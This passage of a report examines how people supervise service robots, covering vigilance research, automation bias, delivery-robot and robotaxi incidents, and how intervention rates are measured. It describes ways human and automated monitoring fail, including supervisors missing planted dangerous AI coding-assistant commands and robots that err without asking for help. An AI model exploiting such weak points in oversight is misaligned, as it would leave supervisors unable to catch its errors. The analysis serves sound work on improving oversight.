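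Other cities have reported less encouraging results. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reports that a robot in Dublin, Ohio, identified no criminal incidents and contributed to no tickets or arrests in nearly 10 months. The robot may have missed crimes, prevented them or patrolled a place that had none. The city ended the trial early because the robot didn't fully meet its needs. In Salem, Oregon, complaints about a car park dropped sharply after a three-month robot patrol had ended, but the police couldn't tell whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices had caused the drop.

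Proof News found 21 security robot deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. That is a poor record, but the count relied partly on news coverage, which probably over-represents failures, and some trials ended for lack of money.

The only figures for response times and false alarm rates seem to come from vendors, and they are hard to interpret. Knightscope's *RTX Risk & Threat Exposure* (2026), a brochure for its remote monitoring service, promises that analysts verify each alert "in seconds". It also gives an average of about two hours, which it calls investigation time in one place and response time in another. Two hours would be reasonable for closing a case but too slow to stop a burglary. The service costs $9 to $11 an hour, compared with $22 to $50 for a guard on site by Knightscope's estimate, but it can't provide a person on site.

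Claims about theft are no better supported. Hodgens quotes a stadium's security director as saying that theft and vandalism fell to zero after Asylon's robot began patrolling an area there. Crowley (2024), in *Humans + Robots + AI*, also written for Asylon, claims that robots reduce attempted theft. Neither source includes a comparison with a similar site that had no robot. A company with several sites could make that comparison by introducing robots at a randomly chosen half of them and counting thefts at every site for a year.

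## Experiments on how well people supervise machines

Security companies publish little about how often their analysts miss an intruder, but psychologists have measured how well people watch and correct machines since the 1940s. Most of their volunteers supervised simulated radar screens, aircraft or industrial plants, and a few supervised robots. People tend to miss rare events, struggle to take over from a machine they have only been watching, accept its mistakes, and neglect one machine while they help another. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

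### Watching for rare events

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay in search of German submarines. Although they were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round in equal steps for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review published by the US National Academies, their accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

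Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, at least half of the total decline came within the first 15 minutes, and *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* notes that it can begin within five minutes if the task is demanding. Jumping spiders show it too. In a comparison described by Klein and Feltmate (2025) in *The vigilance decrement*, people's detection rate fell from about 80 to 70 percent over some 12 minutes, while the spiders' fell from 57 to 40 percent.

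People who miss more signals haven't necessarily become worse at recognising them. They may have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory separates the two. If *H* is the share of signals a person reports and *F* the share of harmless events they report by mistake, then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve: 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, 16 percent becomes −1 and 2.3 percent becomes −2.

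Suppose a supervisor starts a shift by reporting 84 percent of hazards and 16 percent of harmless scenes, which gives a sensitivity of 2. An hour later, they report 50 percent of hazards and 2.3 percent of harmless scenes. Their sensitivity is still 2, but they now miss about three times as many hazards.

Klein and Feltmate describe a dispute of some 60 years over which change causes the decrement. It is hard to settle partly because volunteers often make almost no false reports. If *F* starts at 2.3 percent and has no room to fall, a drop in *H* from 84 to 50 percent looks like a loss of sensitivity from 3 to 2, even if the person has only become more cautious. People also have lapses, when they look away or daydream and report nothing. Recent work by McCarley and colleagues, cited in *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026), found growing caution and more lapses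 but no loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate still think that sensitivity falls in some tasks. But if robot supervisors miss things mainly because of caution and lapses, sharper cameras will do little to help.

People may become more cautious about reporting signals as they learn how rare the signals are. Angus Craig's analysis of 30 published studies supported the idea that people start by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. Some classic tests presented about 30 signals an hour, whereas a robot supervisor may wait weeks for a dangerous error that the robot hasn't reported. Supervisors will probably miss more of these errors than laboratory detection rates suggest. They may do better than those rates at noticing a robot lying in a flower bed, because people detect signals more easily when they stay visible for longer.

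### Taking over after passive monitoring

A supervisor can notice a failure immediately and still handle it badly. When an expert system (software that applies specialists' rules) makes navigation decisions and then fails, people with poor situation awareness take longer to decide what to do, probably because they had been passively receiving its decisions instead of working them out themselves.

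Endsley and Kaber tested different divisions of work between people and machines in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). Thirty people performed a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. While the automation worked, people benefited most when it carried out the actions. After a failure, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

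In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a general version of this finding, that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance while the automation works but makes a failure more damaging. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. Their evidence is an earlier meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which ranked the versions of each system from least to most automated and correlated that ranking with a ranking of people's results. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

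| Measure | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by participants | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

These are moderate averages, and several of the experiments found no effect. The correlation after a breakdown was much worse, −0.90, when the extra automation chose actions as well as analysing the situation. Six experiments included this change, but only two of them seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so −0.90 is weak evidence. The direction is plausible, because someone who has been choosing the actions already knows the reasons for them.

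One of the 18 experiments involved a robot. Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robot arm, and more automation was associated with better routine performance, lower workload and poorer situation awareness. These correlations were among the strongest in the set. A supervisor who takes over a home robot's arm in the middle of a task could also have poor situation awareness.

### Accepting wrong output

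Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found both kinds of error among experts as well as beginners. Training and instructions did not prevent these errors, and teams made them too. Having two analysts check the same alarm may therefore protect less than a company expects.

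In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey and colleagues studied how people come to follow wrong advice. Volunteers supervised a simulated technical process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some didn't check enough information before accepting a wrong diagnosis. Others checked but discounted the readings that contradicted it. Still others looked at the right readings without taking them in.

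Suppose security software labels a stranger at an office door as the night cleaner. Making the analyst open a second camera view before closing the alarm would help only if the analyst would otherwise check too little. It would do much less for an analyst who sees that the stranger has no cleaning equipment and assumes it is in the van. The experiments also found that an aid's failures affected people's later behaviour more than its successes did, which suggests that supervisors should see the software make mistakes before they rely on it.

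Newer evidence from AI coding assistants is consistent with these findings. In Anthropic's experiment, described earlier, testers blocked fewer planted dangerous commands as a session went on. The decline could reflect growing trust, fatigue or a habit of clicking "yes", but the result doesn't show which.

### Dividing attention between robots

Complacency is most likely when other tasks compete for the supervisor's attention, according to Parasuraman and Manzey. A supervisor who catches every error while watching one robot may therefore miss many when 19 others also need help.

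Older experiments with several displays gave conflicting results. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes a test in which people who monitored three displays began to miss more signals almost immediately. But in other tests with 6 to 36 sources, performance hardly declined over several hours, though people still missed many signals. Some variety may keep people alert, while too much overwhelms them. The tests with more sources also show why a company should measure how many events its supervisors miss, since their detection rate can be low even when it doesn't decline.

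With robots, the clearest measurement remains the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, in which unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting.

Dividing attention is harder still when robots talk to customers. *Designing robot-to-robot interaction to support early-stage engagement in a teleoperated Robot Avatar* describes remote staff who serve customers through robots in cafés and shops. A delivery robot can wait 30 seconds at a kerb, but a customer who asks a question and gets no answer may walk away. Two customers may also speak at once, and an operator can't follow both conversations properly. The researchers have robots interact with each other to engage a customer at the start. That might also give a busy operator a few seconds to finish another conversation, but success at attracting customers wouldn't show that an operator can handle two at once.

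### When novices and experts intervene

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) studied how experience affects a supervisor's decisions. They asked 27 people to watch a simulated tracked robot explore four tunnels. Each participant could intervene once per tunnel by placing waypoints for the robot to drive to.

Every participant saw the same recording until they intervened. The robot got stuck where the researchers had planned, and they used 10 seconds after that point as the reference time for help. Afterwards, they ran the simulation forward from each intervention to see how much of the tunnel the robot would explore.

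| | Novices | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 11 | 11 | 5 |
| When they intervened | Earliest | Later, closer to the planned failure | Later, closer to the planned failure |
| Waypoints | Often pointed the robot the wrong way | Often pointed the robot the wrong way | Consistent, and pointed away from the trouble |
| Area explored afterwards | No significant gain over the robot alone | Significant gain | Significant gain, and the largest area |
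| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 6.8 |

Novices reacted to obvious signs, such as a robot standing near a wall. Experts gave the robot more time because they knew it sometimes freed itself. Most novices, intermediates and experts placed waypoints close to the robot, so the groups differed mainly in the direction they sent it. In the first tunnel, novices and intermediates sent it into a narrow passage without recognising the difficulty.

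In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It made its real mistake near the end, when it turned back into a tunnel it had already explored instead of entering a new one. Few participants noticed, although they had been watching the whole time.

Novices were as confident as experts, although only 19 participants gave usable ratings. Confidence was therefore a poor guide to skill, and companies may be wrong to let new supervisors work alone once they feel ready.

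Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help rather than having to decide for themselves when to step in. The preference was strongest among novices, but the difference between groups was not statistically significant. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues suggest that robots could estimate a supervisor's expertise from their behaviour, then give novices more guidance and interrupt experts less.

That is a reasonable idea to test, but with only five experts, the experiment is too small to settle it. The choice of tunnel also affected the timing of interventions more than expertise did. The analysis seems to treat the 108 runs as independent, although each person did four, which would make the differences look more certain than they are. Because participants could intervene only once, a novice who acted too early could not correct the mistake, whereas a working supervisor often could.

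### Breaks and staged events

*Underload on the Road*, a study of drivers in partially automated cars, summarises research that found most of the loss of vigilance occurs in the first 15 minutes, after which performance levels off. Cutting an eight-hour shift to four hours would therefore probably do little for vigilance. It may still reduce ordinary tiredness, but breaks within the shift matter more.

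Mackworth found that a half-hour break, or even a telephone call, could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1958 experiment by Jenkins in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Such breaks take up about a tenth of the watch, and a company has to have someone else watch the robots during them. Two supervisors could alternate every 20 minutes between watching robots and writing reports. They would need a good handover, because the person returning to the screens would know less about what the robots had been doing.

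Feedback on performance also helps, so a company could occasionally show its supervisors a recorded hazard, such as a robot heading for wet concrete, and immediately tell them whether they caught it. Making hazards more frequent in this way may also help. In experiments, people report a larger share of signals when signals are common, and people who train with frequent signals continue to do better when signals become rarer.

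Baddeley and Colquhoun had people look for a larger disc in rows of six, and varied the share of rows that contained one from 2 to 36 percent. When targets were more common, people reported more of the real ones but also raised more false alarms. Catching more targets is worth the extra false alarms for a robot near a road, where a needless stop does little harm, but less so for an analyst who may send a guard after somebody.

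Staged events also measure how well supervisors perform. If supervisors catch 80 of 100, their true detection rate for events of that kind is probably between about 72 and 88 percent. The staged events have to look like ordinary video and vary enough that supervisors don't learn to recognise them. Responding to one should not stop a real robot.

### Training and explanations

Practice helps most when a hazard looks much the same each time. In an experiment by Fisk and Schneider, people practised a detection task over several hundred trials until they could do it almost automatically, and their performance then stayed steady throughout the watch. A supervisor could probably learn to spot a tipped-over robot in this way. Wet concrete is harder to learn to spot because its appearance changes with the light and the surroundings.

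Experiencing failures during training can make people check automation more carefully. The training should include cases where the robot appears confident but is wrong, because a trainee who sees only blocked paths will learn to respond when the robot calls for help but not to question it. Training has limits, though. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that experts still show automation bias and that simple practice doesn't remove complacency.

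The evidence that explanations help is weaker than their popularity suggests. In research by Conlon and colleagues, a robot told people how confident it was that it could do a task, but novices in particular ignored this information, and problems with trust and performance remained. The meta-analysis of 18 experiments did not find a benefit from clearer displays of what the automation was doing, though it included too few experiments to rule one out.

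An explanation probably works better when it gives the supervisor something to check. If a robot reports "I think the grey area is dry pavement", the supervisor knows where to look and can disagree if they see fresh concrete there. "I am 93 percent confident that the path is clear" includes no such detail, so the supervisor is more likely to just agree. Even a checkable explanation helps only if the supervisor looks, and if it is based on the robot's own mistaken analysis, it may make the error more convincing.

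### Alerts and lost context

Alerts are the best-supported way to help people supervise robots that work normally most of the time. In the Spot robot field trial described earlier, people who had other work to do explored more ground with alerts than without them, and reported a lower workload. Participants in the tunnel experiment also wanted alerts, even though they had nothing else to do.

A supervisor who responds only to alerts hasn't seen what led up to them. In the earlier example of a robot blocked by bicycles, reading the scene took 8 of the supervisor's 15 seconds. If 20 robots together make 10 such requests an hour, that adds up to 80 seconds, far less time than a person would spend watching the robots continuously. Responding only to alerts is clearly worthwhile when a robot can wait, but 8 seconds may be too long when it has stopped halfway across a road.

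Alerts also cover only the problems that software can recognise. An alert for lack of movement would probably have missed the mistake in the third tunnel, because the robot was still moving. One that tracked newly explored ground might have caught it.

Supervisors can regain some context by making occasional real choices. The lumberjack findings suggest that people cope better with failures when they have helped choose the actions. For example, a robot could ask its supervisor to pick between two routes at the start of a trip. Studies don't seem to have established how many choices keep robot supervisors informed without wearing them out.

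Too many alerts can cause alert fatigue. Craig's work suggests that people respond less often to a signal when it is less often real. If only one call in 45 matters, as in the earlier cost example, a supervisor may learn to answer every call with a quick "carry on". Raising the threshold for alerts about minor problems would make the remaining alerts more credible, but more deliveries would fail.

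### A second automated monitor

A second monitor can catch errors that the robot's own software misses. If the robot's detector misses 10 percent of errors and the second monitor misses 20 percent, together they miss 2 percent, provided their failures are independent. If both rely on the same blurred camera, they could still miss 10 percent. The second monitor should therefore use different evidence, such as wheel slip or a fixed camera in the corridor.

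A second monitor will also add false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless events and they rarely flag the same ones, the supervisor receives nearly twice as many false alarms as with one monitor. This could make the supervisor more reluctant to respond, which would undo part of the gain. Requiring both monitors to agree would reduce false alarms, but if their failures are independent, as in this example, it would miss 28 percent of errors, because an error that either monitor missed would raise no alarm. It may be better to let either monitor slow the robot down, but interrupt the supervisor only when the signal is strong or both monitors agree.

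Software can also monitor the supervisor. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe research in which patterns in response times helped identify approaching lapses of attention. Jenkins's much earlier experiment offers some support, because people detected the other signals best when they were responding quickly to lights. A company could offer supervisors a break when their answers to routine robot requests slow down. However, a slow answer may mean only that the question was hard, and supervisors who expect punishment for slowness may start answering without looking.

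### From the laboratory to paid supervisors

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis, so the results may overstate how much difficulty experienced workers have. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this with licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scale simulator (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2019). The crews' situation awareness improved with more automation, and their workload and performance during failures did not change in the way the lumberjack effect predicts.

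Wickens and colleagues object that the automation in that study never failed. The fault was in a valve, while the software that guided the crews through their procedures kept working. They also point out that the study measured situation awareness by asking operators which readings mattered instead of what the readings were, that only eight crews worked in each condition, and that the operators' own ratings did suggest they had become more detached.

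The objection about the valve seems decisive on the question of the lumberjack effect, but it leaves the useful result that automation may help experts deal with faults outside the automation, even if it makes them less prepared for the automation's own mistakes. Similarly, someone supervising a robot may cope well with a broken wheel while the diagnostic software works, but badly when that software reports a healthy wheel as broken.

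Evidence from other experienced workers is mixed. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. tested experts in a realistic simulation and confirmed some of the laboratory findings. The airline pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment often approved actions that conflicted with their goals. Research on drivers is harder to interpret because the earlier studies described by Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road.

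Controlled experiments on paid supervisors of service robots remain hard to find, even in 2025 and 2026. The two recent robot studies by Jiang's teams relied mostly on novices or research staff, and Zhou and colleagues studied only novices watching recordings. Paid supervisors know the routes and have months of practice, which should help. But they also work whole shifts, may answer to a manager who counts requests per hour, and see far fewer dangerous failures than volunteers do, so applying the laboratory percentages directly to them would be unwise.

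The basic weaknesses probably still carry over, since radar crews lost vigilance even with lives at stake and experts show automation bias. An operating company could measure these effects among its own staff by randomly assigning supervisors to different break schedules, staging the same hazards for all of them, and comparing how many they catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

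## What deployed robots show about supervision

The public record of service robots at work consists mostly of accidents that somebody filmed or reported and figures that companies chose to publish. It can't show how often supervision fails, but it does show three ways it can fail. A robot may make a mistake without requesting help, it may request help when no supervisor is free, or a supervisor may give it the wrong answer. Hiring more supervisors shortens the wait for an answer but doesn't help when a robot fails to request one.

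### A red light in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a Starship robot delivering for the platform Bolt drove onto a pedestrian crossing in Tallinn, Estonia, against a red light. A city bus braked sharply but still hit it. Standing passengers fell, and the bus company, Tallinn Transport, reported up to nine injured, according to Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026).

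Starship said the robot misread the signal because of the night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the pedestrian and vehicle signals. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, an entry in a register of robot incidents, adds that the company routed its robots away from the junction while it investigated. Starship also announced software changes, according to AI Incident Database's *Starship Technologies*.

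Starship's rule that a robot in doubt will not cross works only if the software recognizes its uncertainty. If it mistook the red light for green, it had no reason to wait or call a supervisor. Starship's robots normally cross without active human supervision, so most likely the robot didn't ask for help and nobody was watching. But a supervisor could also have approved the crossing from a camera image with the same glare. Starship's log of help requests would show whether a supervisor was involved.

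The two companies also disagree about what happened next. Kaper (2026) reports in *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* that a camera on the bus recorded the robot being pushed across the road. Tallinn Transport says that the robot then left before the police arrived, which may be an offence. "The robot fled, if you can put it that way," one of its officials told the broadcaster ERR, according to Wilkins (2026) in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries*. Starship disputes this, and The Machine Record reports that Starship's data show the robot "was moved" out of the traffic and then waited at the roadside for some minutes.

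Both accounts could be true if the robot waited for several minutes and drove off before the police came. The important detail for supervision is whether a supervisor or the software moved it. If a supervisor did, a person was dealing with the crash almost at once and may have chosen to let the robot leave. If the software did, it may have handled the collision with the bus as an ordinary obstacle to drive around.

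A supervisor who was only watching probably could not have reacted in time to prevent the crash. Someone would have had to check the light before the robot set off.

Random checks, which an earlier section recommended for finding confident errors, are also unlikely to catch an error as rare as this one may be. If robots misread a signal once in a million crossings, Starship's fleet, which makes 125,000 crossings a day, would do so about every eight days. A supervisor who checked 1,000 random crossings would have a 99.9 percent chance of finding no misread signals. A second automatic check seems more promising. For example, the robot could wait if its camera system detects a green light while traffic is still moving across its path.

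### Other errors without a request

*Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), a police report from Arizona State University, describes a simpler error. A parking worker waited for a Starship robot to pass and then walked behind it. The robot suddenly reversed and knocked her down. It drove forward a few feet, reversed towards her again as she lay on the ground, and then left, almost driving into the path of a car. She had back pain and a cut about 4 inches (10 centimetres) long on her arm.

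It is unclear whether a supervisor saw any of this. Campus cameras recorded it, but Starship told the officer that the robot's footage would be available about 24 hours after the robot returned to its dock. A supervisor may have had live video, but a company that waits a day for the recording will find it hard to decide whether a robot that has just hit someone should keep driving.

On 22 March 2026, a Serve robot in Chicago drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter. Ali Kashani, Serve's chief executive, said that three sensors had failed at the same time, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026). He called this unusual because when one sensor misses something, the others normally detect it. But cameras and lasers can both miss clean glass because light passes through it, so neither can be relied on to correct the other. Malakhi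 Hopkins, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, is therefore working on an ultrasonic sensor, since glass blocks sound.

A robot can also cause trouble while its software classifies its behaviour as correct, for example as giving way to a pedestrian, and then nothing prompts it to ask for help. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Serve said nobody was controlling the robot remotely and blamed the system that predicts where pedestrians will go so that the robot can give way.

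### When help is busy or too far away

The San Francisco blackout is the clearest case of robots requesting help when too few people were free to respond. An operating company can also cause a surge in requests by itself. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago pavement after a "deployment error" made them all reroute as they left their station (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Coco didn't say whether its supervisors struggled to keep up, but a shared error like this could start a queue of requests.

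Sometimes a supervisor is free to respond but still can't help. In Miami, a train destroyed a Coco robot from a fleet with human "safety pilots", according to OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robot Destroyed by Train After Malfunction in Miami* (2026), an AI-generated summary. If the robot's hardware failed, no command from a pilot would have moved it. The AI Incident Database lists a similar case from 2022, in which a freight train in Oregon ran over a stranded Starship robot. Such cases don't fit neatly into the three kinds of failure, because the robots needed someone beside the track or a call to the railway.

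### A wrong answer in Austin

The best-documented wrong answer involves a robotaxi. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to reconstruct what happened next in its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

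1. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
2. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance staff a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus.
4. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
5. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody crashed. When the NTSB published this account on 3 March, it had not yet determined the probable cause.

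The car had done the right thing by stopping, and human help turned that into a violation. The cost rule in an earlier section left out this possibility. Let *p* be the chance that the robot is wrong on its own, *e* the share of its errors that a supervisor corrects, and *m* the share of its right decisions that a supervisor spoils. Asking then reduces the number of errors only when

*p* · *e* > (1 − *p*) · *m*, which is the same as *p* > *m* / (*e* + *m*).

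If supervisors correct 90 percent of errors and spoil 1 percent of right decisions, a robot that is wrong less than about 1.1 percent of the time does better without them. The supervisors therefore have to improve along with the robots, or their help will eventually do more harm than good. (The rule treats all errors as equally bad. Unnecessary waiting behind a parked bus is much less serious than driving past children.)

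All seven companies that replied to Senator Markey said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo said its software can reject a suggestion "if it deems it appropriate". Markey's office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances, and it does, at least for factual questions that the car can't answer by itself.

The office also asks whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the picture. Neither seems the most likely cause, because the agent was in Michigan rather than at one of Waymo's overseas sites, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when the stop arms stay out. The four cars that had already driven past may have made the bus look as though it wasn't loading, but this is a guess.

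A safer design could accept a "yes" from one person, since that answer keeps the car where it is, but require a second person to agree to a "no", which sends the car past a bus that may be loading children. The second person should look at a different camera view, because two people who see the same unclear picture will often make the same mistake.

Waymo told US regulators on 10 December 2025 that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles for a software update, after several of its cars passed stopped school buses. An update can improve the software's judgement, but it protects against a person's wrong answer only if it also changes what the car does with that answer.

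### Mistakes under direct human control

Two days after the Serve crash, a Coco robot hit another bus shelter in Chicago. Carl Hansen, a Coco vice president, said that dull light had made the glass hard for the sensors to detect, and that a remote operator had chosen to drive through the shelter to get around a post. According to the accounts that GRASP Lab republished, Serve's software and Coco's operator had therefore both failed to avoid the same hazard.

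Coco gave its operators more training and told them never to send a robot through a bus shelter, however clear the way looks. This is a good rule because it doesn't depend on anyone seeing the glass. Serve changed its software so that robots slow down near shelters. Marking shelters as closed on the map would go further, since the robot could then reject an operator's command to enter one.

In July 2026, a remotely driven taxi operated by Bliq collided with a car in Tallinn. IntelliNews' *Estonia's first remote taxi crash highlights legal grey areas* reports that the taxi's driver was about 15 kilometres away and, according to the police, drove into the junction after stopping at a red light. Nobody was hurt, and Bliq said that the vehicle's systems had worked normally. A taxi differs from a delivery robot, but the case shows that having a person in the loop throughout doesn't eliminate errors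 at junctions.

### Why prevented accidents leave so little trace

Supervisors almost certainly prevent some harm, but a record of accidents alone would make them look useless, because it would include only cases in which they failed or were absent. Serve Robotics' supervisors watch the fleet by video and help at crossings or when a robot can't get past something, according to the company's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to US regulators, for 2025. Some of that help must have kept robots out of the way of cars, but well-documented cases are hard to find.

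Accidents that supervisors prevent are hard to count, partly because they produce no injury, police report or viral video to bring them into an incident register. Nobody can be sure, either, what would have happened without the supervisor. If a supervisor stops a robot a metre from a kerb, the robot's own sensors might have detected the edge half a second later, so the supervisor may not have prevented an accident.

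Companies also have mixed motives for publishing cases in which a supervisor rescued a robot. Each case shows that supervisors are useful, but also that the robot was about to make a serious mistake. Serve's annual report lists human supervision among the possible causes of safety incidents that could injure someone.

A company could estimate how many accidents its supervisors prevent by replaying their interventions in simulation without the supervisor's command. If 1,000 replays ended in 12 collisions, the supervisors would have prevented about 12, provided that the simulation accurately reproduces the robot and the people around it. This is hard to achieve, since a simulated cyclist may not swerve as a real one would. But the company already has the recordings, and even a rough estimate would be better than anecdotes.

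### Rates that companies don't publish

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies how often their remote staff intervene, and all seven refused to answer. His office objects that the public can't judge how autonomous the vehicles are without this information. It is most worried about Tesla's refusal because Tesla's remote staff can drive the cars as well as advise them.

Each company could publish how often its cars request help, with a definition of what counts as a request. It could also publish the share of answers that later turned out to be wrong, which would have been the most useful figure in the Austin case. The companies could object that outsiders would misread the numbers, because a cautious car that requests help at every school bus would look less capable than a reckless one that never does. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but it doesn't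 justify withholding everything.

Delivery companies seldom publish rates either, and those they announce can be hard to interpret. In December 2026, Serve announced navigation software that replaced hand-written rules with a single learned model. According to Rojas, the early rollout reduced supervisor interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than 50 percent in difficult, crowded places. Rojas's account does not include the starting rate, the unit, or the number of robots or trips.

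Without a starting rate, a one-third reduction in interventions could mean a drop from three per delivery to two, or from three per hundred deliveries to two. People are still steering the robots through much of the working day if each delivery needs three interventions, but one person might cover a large fleet if a hundred deliveries need only three.

The unit of the intervention rate has to be stated because the robots also got faster. Suppose a robot travels at 4 kilometres an hour and needs help four times an hour, or once per kilometre. If its speed rises by 50 percent, to 6 kilometres an hour, and it still needs help four times an hour, interventions per kilometre fall by a third, to 0.67, but the supervisor is as busy as before. This can't explain Serve's whole result, because the increase in speed applied only to difficult places, while the reduction in interventions applied to all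 places.

A new model may also trigger fewer requests for help because it is more confident than the old rules without being more accurate. In that case, it would make more undetected errors. To rule this out, Serve would have to publish collisions and near misses for the same robots over the same period.

### Comparing the measures

Four common measures are interventions per trip, interventions per kilometre, the share of distance travelled without human help, and harm per kilometre. They can rank the same two fleets differently.

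| | Campus fleet | City fleet | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| Total distance | 1,000 km | 4,000 km | |
| Interventions | 100 | 200 | |
| Distance under human control | 1 km | 20 km | |
| Injuries | 0 | 1 | |
| Interventions per trip | 0.1 | 0.2 | Campus |
| Interventions per kilometre | 0.1 | 0.05 | City |
| Share of distance without help | 99.9% | 99.5% | Campus |
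| Injuries per million kilometres | 0 | 250 | Campus |

The city fleet looks worse on interventions per trip partly because its trips are four times as long. Measuring interventions per kilometre corrects for trip length, but a company can lower that rate by adding long, easy stretches, such as an empty riverside path. Both measures count a two-second confirmation the same as a ten-minute rescue.

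Baemin's 99.2 percent is a share of distance, a measure that counts human help only while the robot moves under human control. By this measure, the Waymo agent's "No" in Austin would count as zero metres, because the agent only answered a question and the car drove itself past the bus.

Companies' counts of interventions also omit help from strangers unless somebody records it. Rojas mentions researchers who studied online videos of delivery robots and found seven pedestrians pushing a stuck robot. If a push frees the robot before it calls a supervisor, the company may record a trip with no intervention.

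The three measures based on help also improve when a robot asks for help less often, regardless of the outcome. The Tallinn robot probably crossed without asking. If so, it did not add to Starship's count of interventions until after the bus had hit it.

Harm per kilometre comes closest to what the public cares about, but injuries are too rare to compare small fleets this way. The campus fleet's record of no injuries is weak evidence of safety, because a fleet that injured 3,000 people per million kilometres would still have a 5 percent chance of injuring nobody in its first 1,000 kilometres. The city fleet had one injury in 4,000 kilometres, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 6 to 1,400 injuries per million kilometres.

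The result also depends on what counts as harm and how narrowly incidents are categorized. In Tallinn, the nine injured people were inside a bus and the robot never touched them, so a count of people struck by robots would leave them out. Coco said that its shelter crash was the "first incident of this kind" in more than a million miles of deliveries. That may be true of bus shelters, but a train had hit one of its robots two months earlier.

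A company that operates robots and wants outsiders to understand how they perform would publish these figures together: requests and interventions per hour of driving, the time robots wait for an answer, the share of answers that are wrong, and all injuries involving a robot, even those without contact.

### What a fair test would need

Comparing the accident rates of supervised and unsupervised robots would not show whether supervision works. Companies tend to assign supervisors to the hardest streets, so supervised robots could have more accidents even if their supervisors were excellent. Comparing the same fleet before and after a change in supervision would not isolate the effect of supervision either, because the software, weather and routes also change.

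A fair test would use the same robots and software in the same district, and randomly choose for each shift whether supervisors watched continuously or only answered calls. It should randomize whole shifts rather than single trips, because a supervisor who is busy with one robot has less time for the others. Sending robots out near traffic with no help at all would be hard to justify, but several companies already rely on help given only on request, so comparing that with continuous watching would not expose anyone to a new kind of risk.

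The company would have to decide in advance what to count, including blocked ramps, delayed ambulances and injuries to people the robot never touched. The people who judge the recordings shouldn't know which kind of shift each one shows. The company should also report how many robots each supervisor had and how long each worked without a break, since a poor result with 40 robots per person would be weak evidence about how well one person can supervise 5.

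The main obstacle to such a test is the distance the robots would have to drive. Suppose robots that get help on request seriously injure someone once in a million kilometres, and watching them continuously halves that rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the test would need about 46 million kilometres under each arrangement, or 92 million in total. A fleet of 2,000 robots, each driving 20 kilometres a day, would take more than six years to cover that distance.

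If near misses were 100 times as common as serious injuries, the same fleet could compare them in 23 days. The result would be useful only if near misses predict injuries, and they may not. A robot that often brakes late for pedestrians could have many near misses and few injuries, while one that misreads a traffic light on rare occasions could have the opposite record. Staged hazards on a closed site, with actors and dummies, would provide some of the missing evidence.

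Ordinary shifts would almost never include a blackout or a faulty map update, so the test would need drills in which many robots need help at the same time. The drill results would need to be reported separately, because an arrangement that works well on a normal day may have the fewest spare staff.

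## What the law requires and who is answerable

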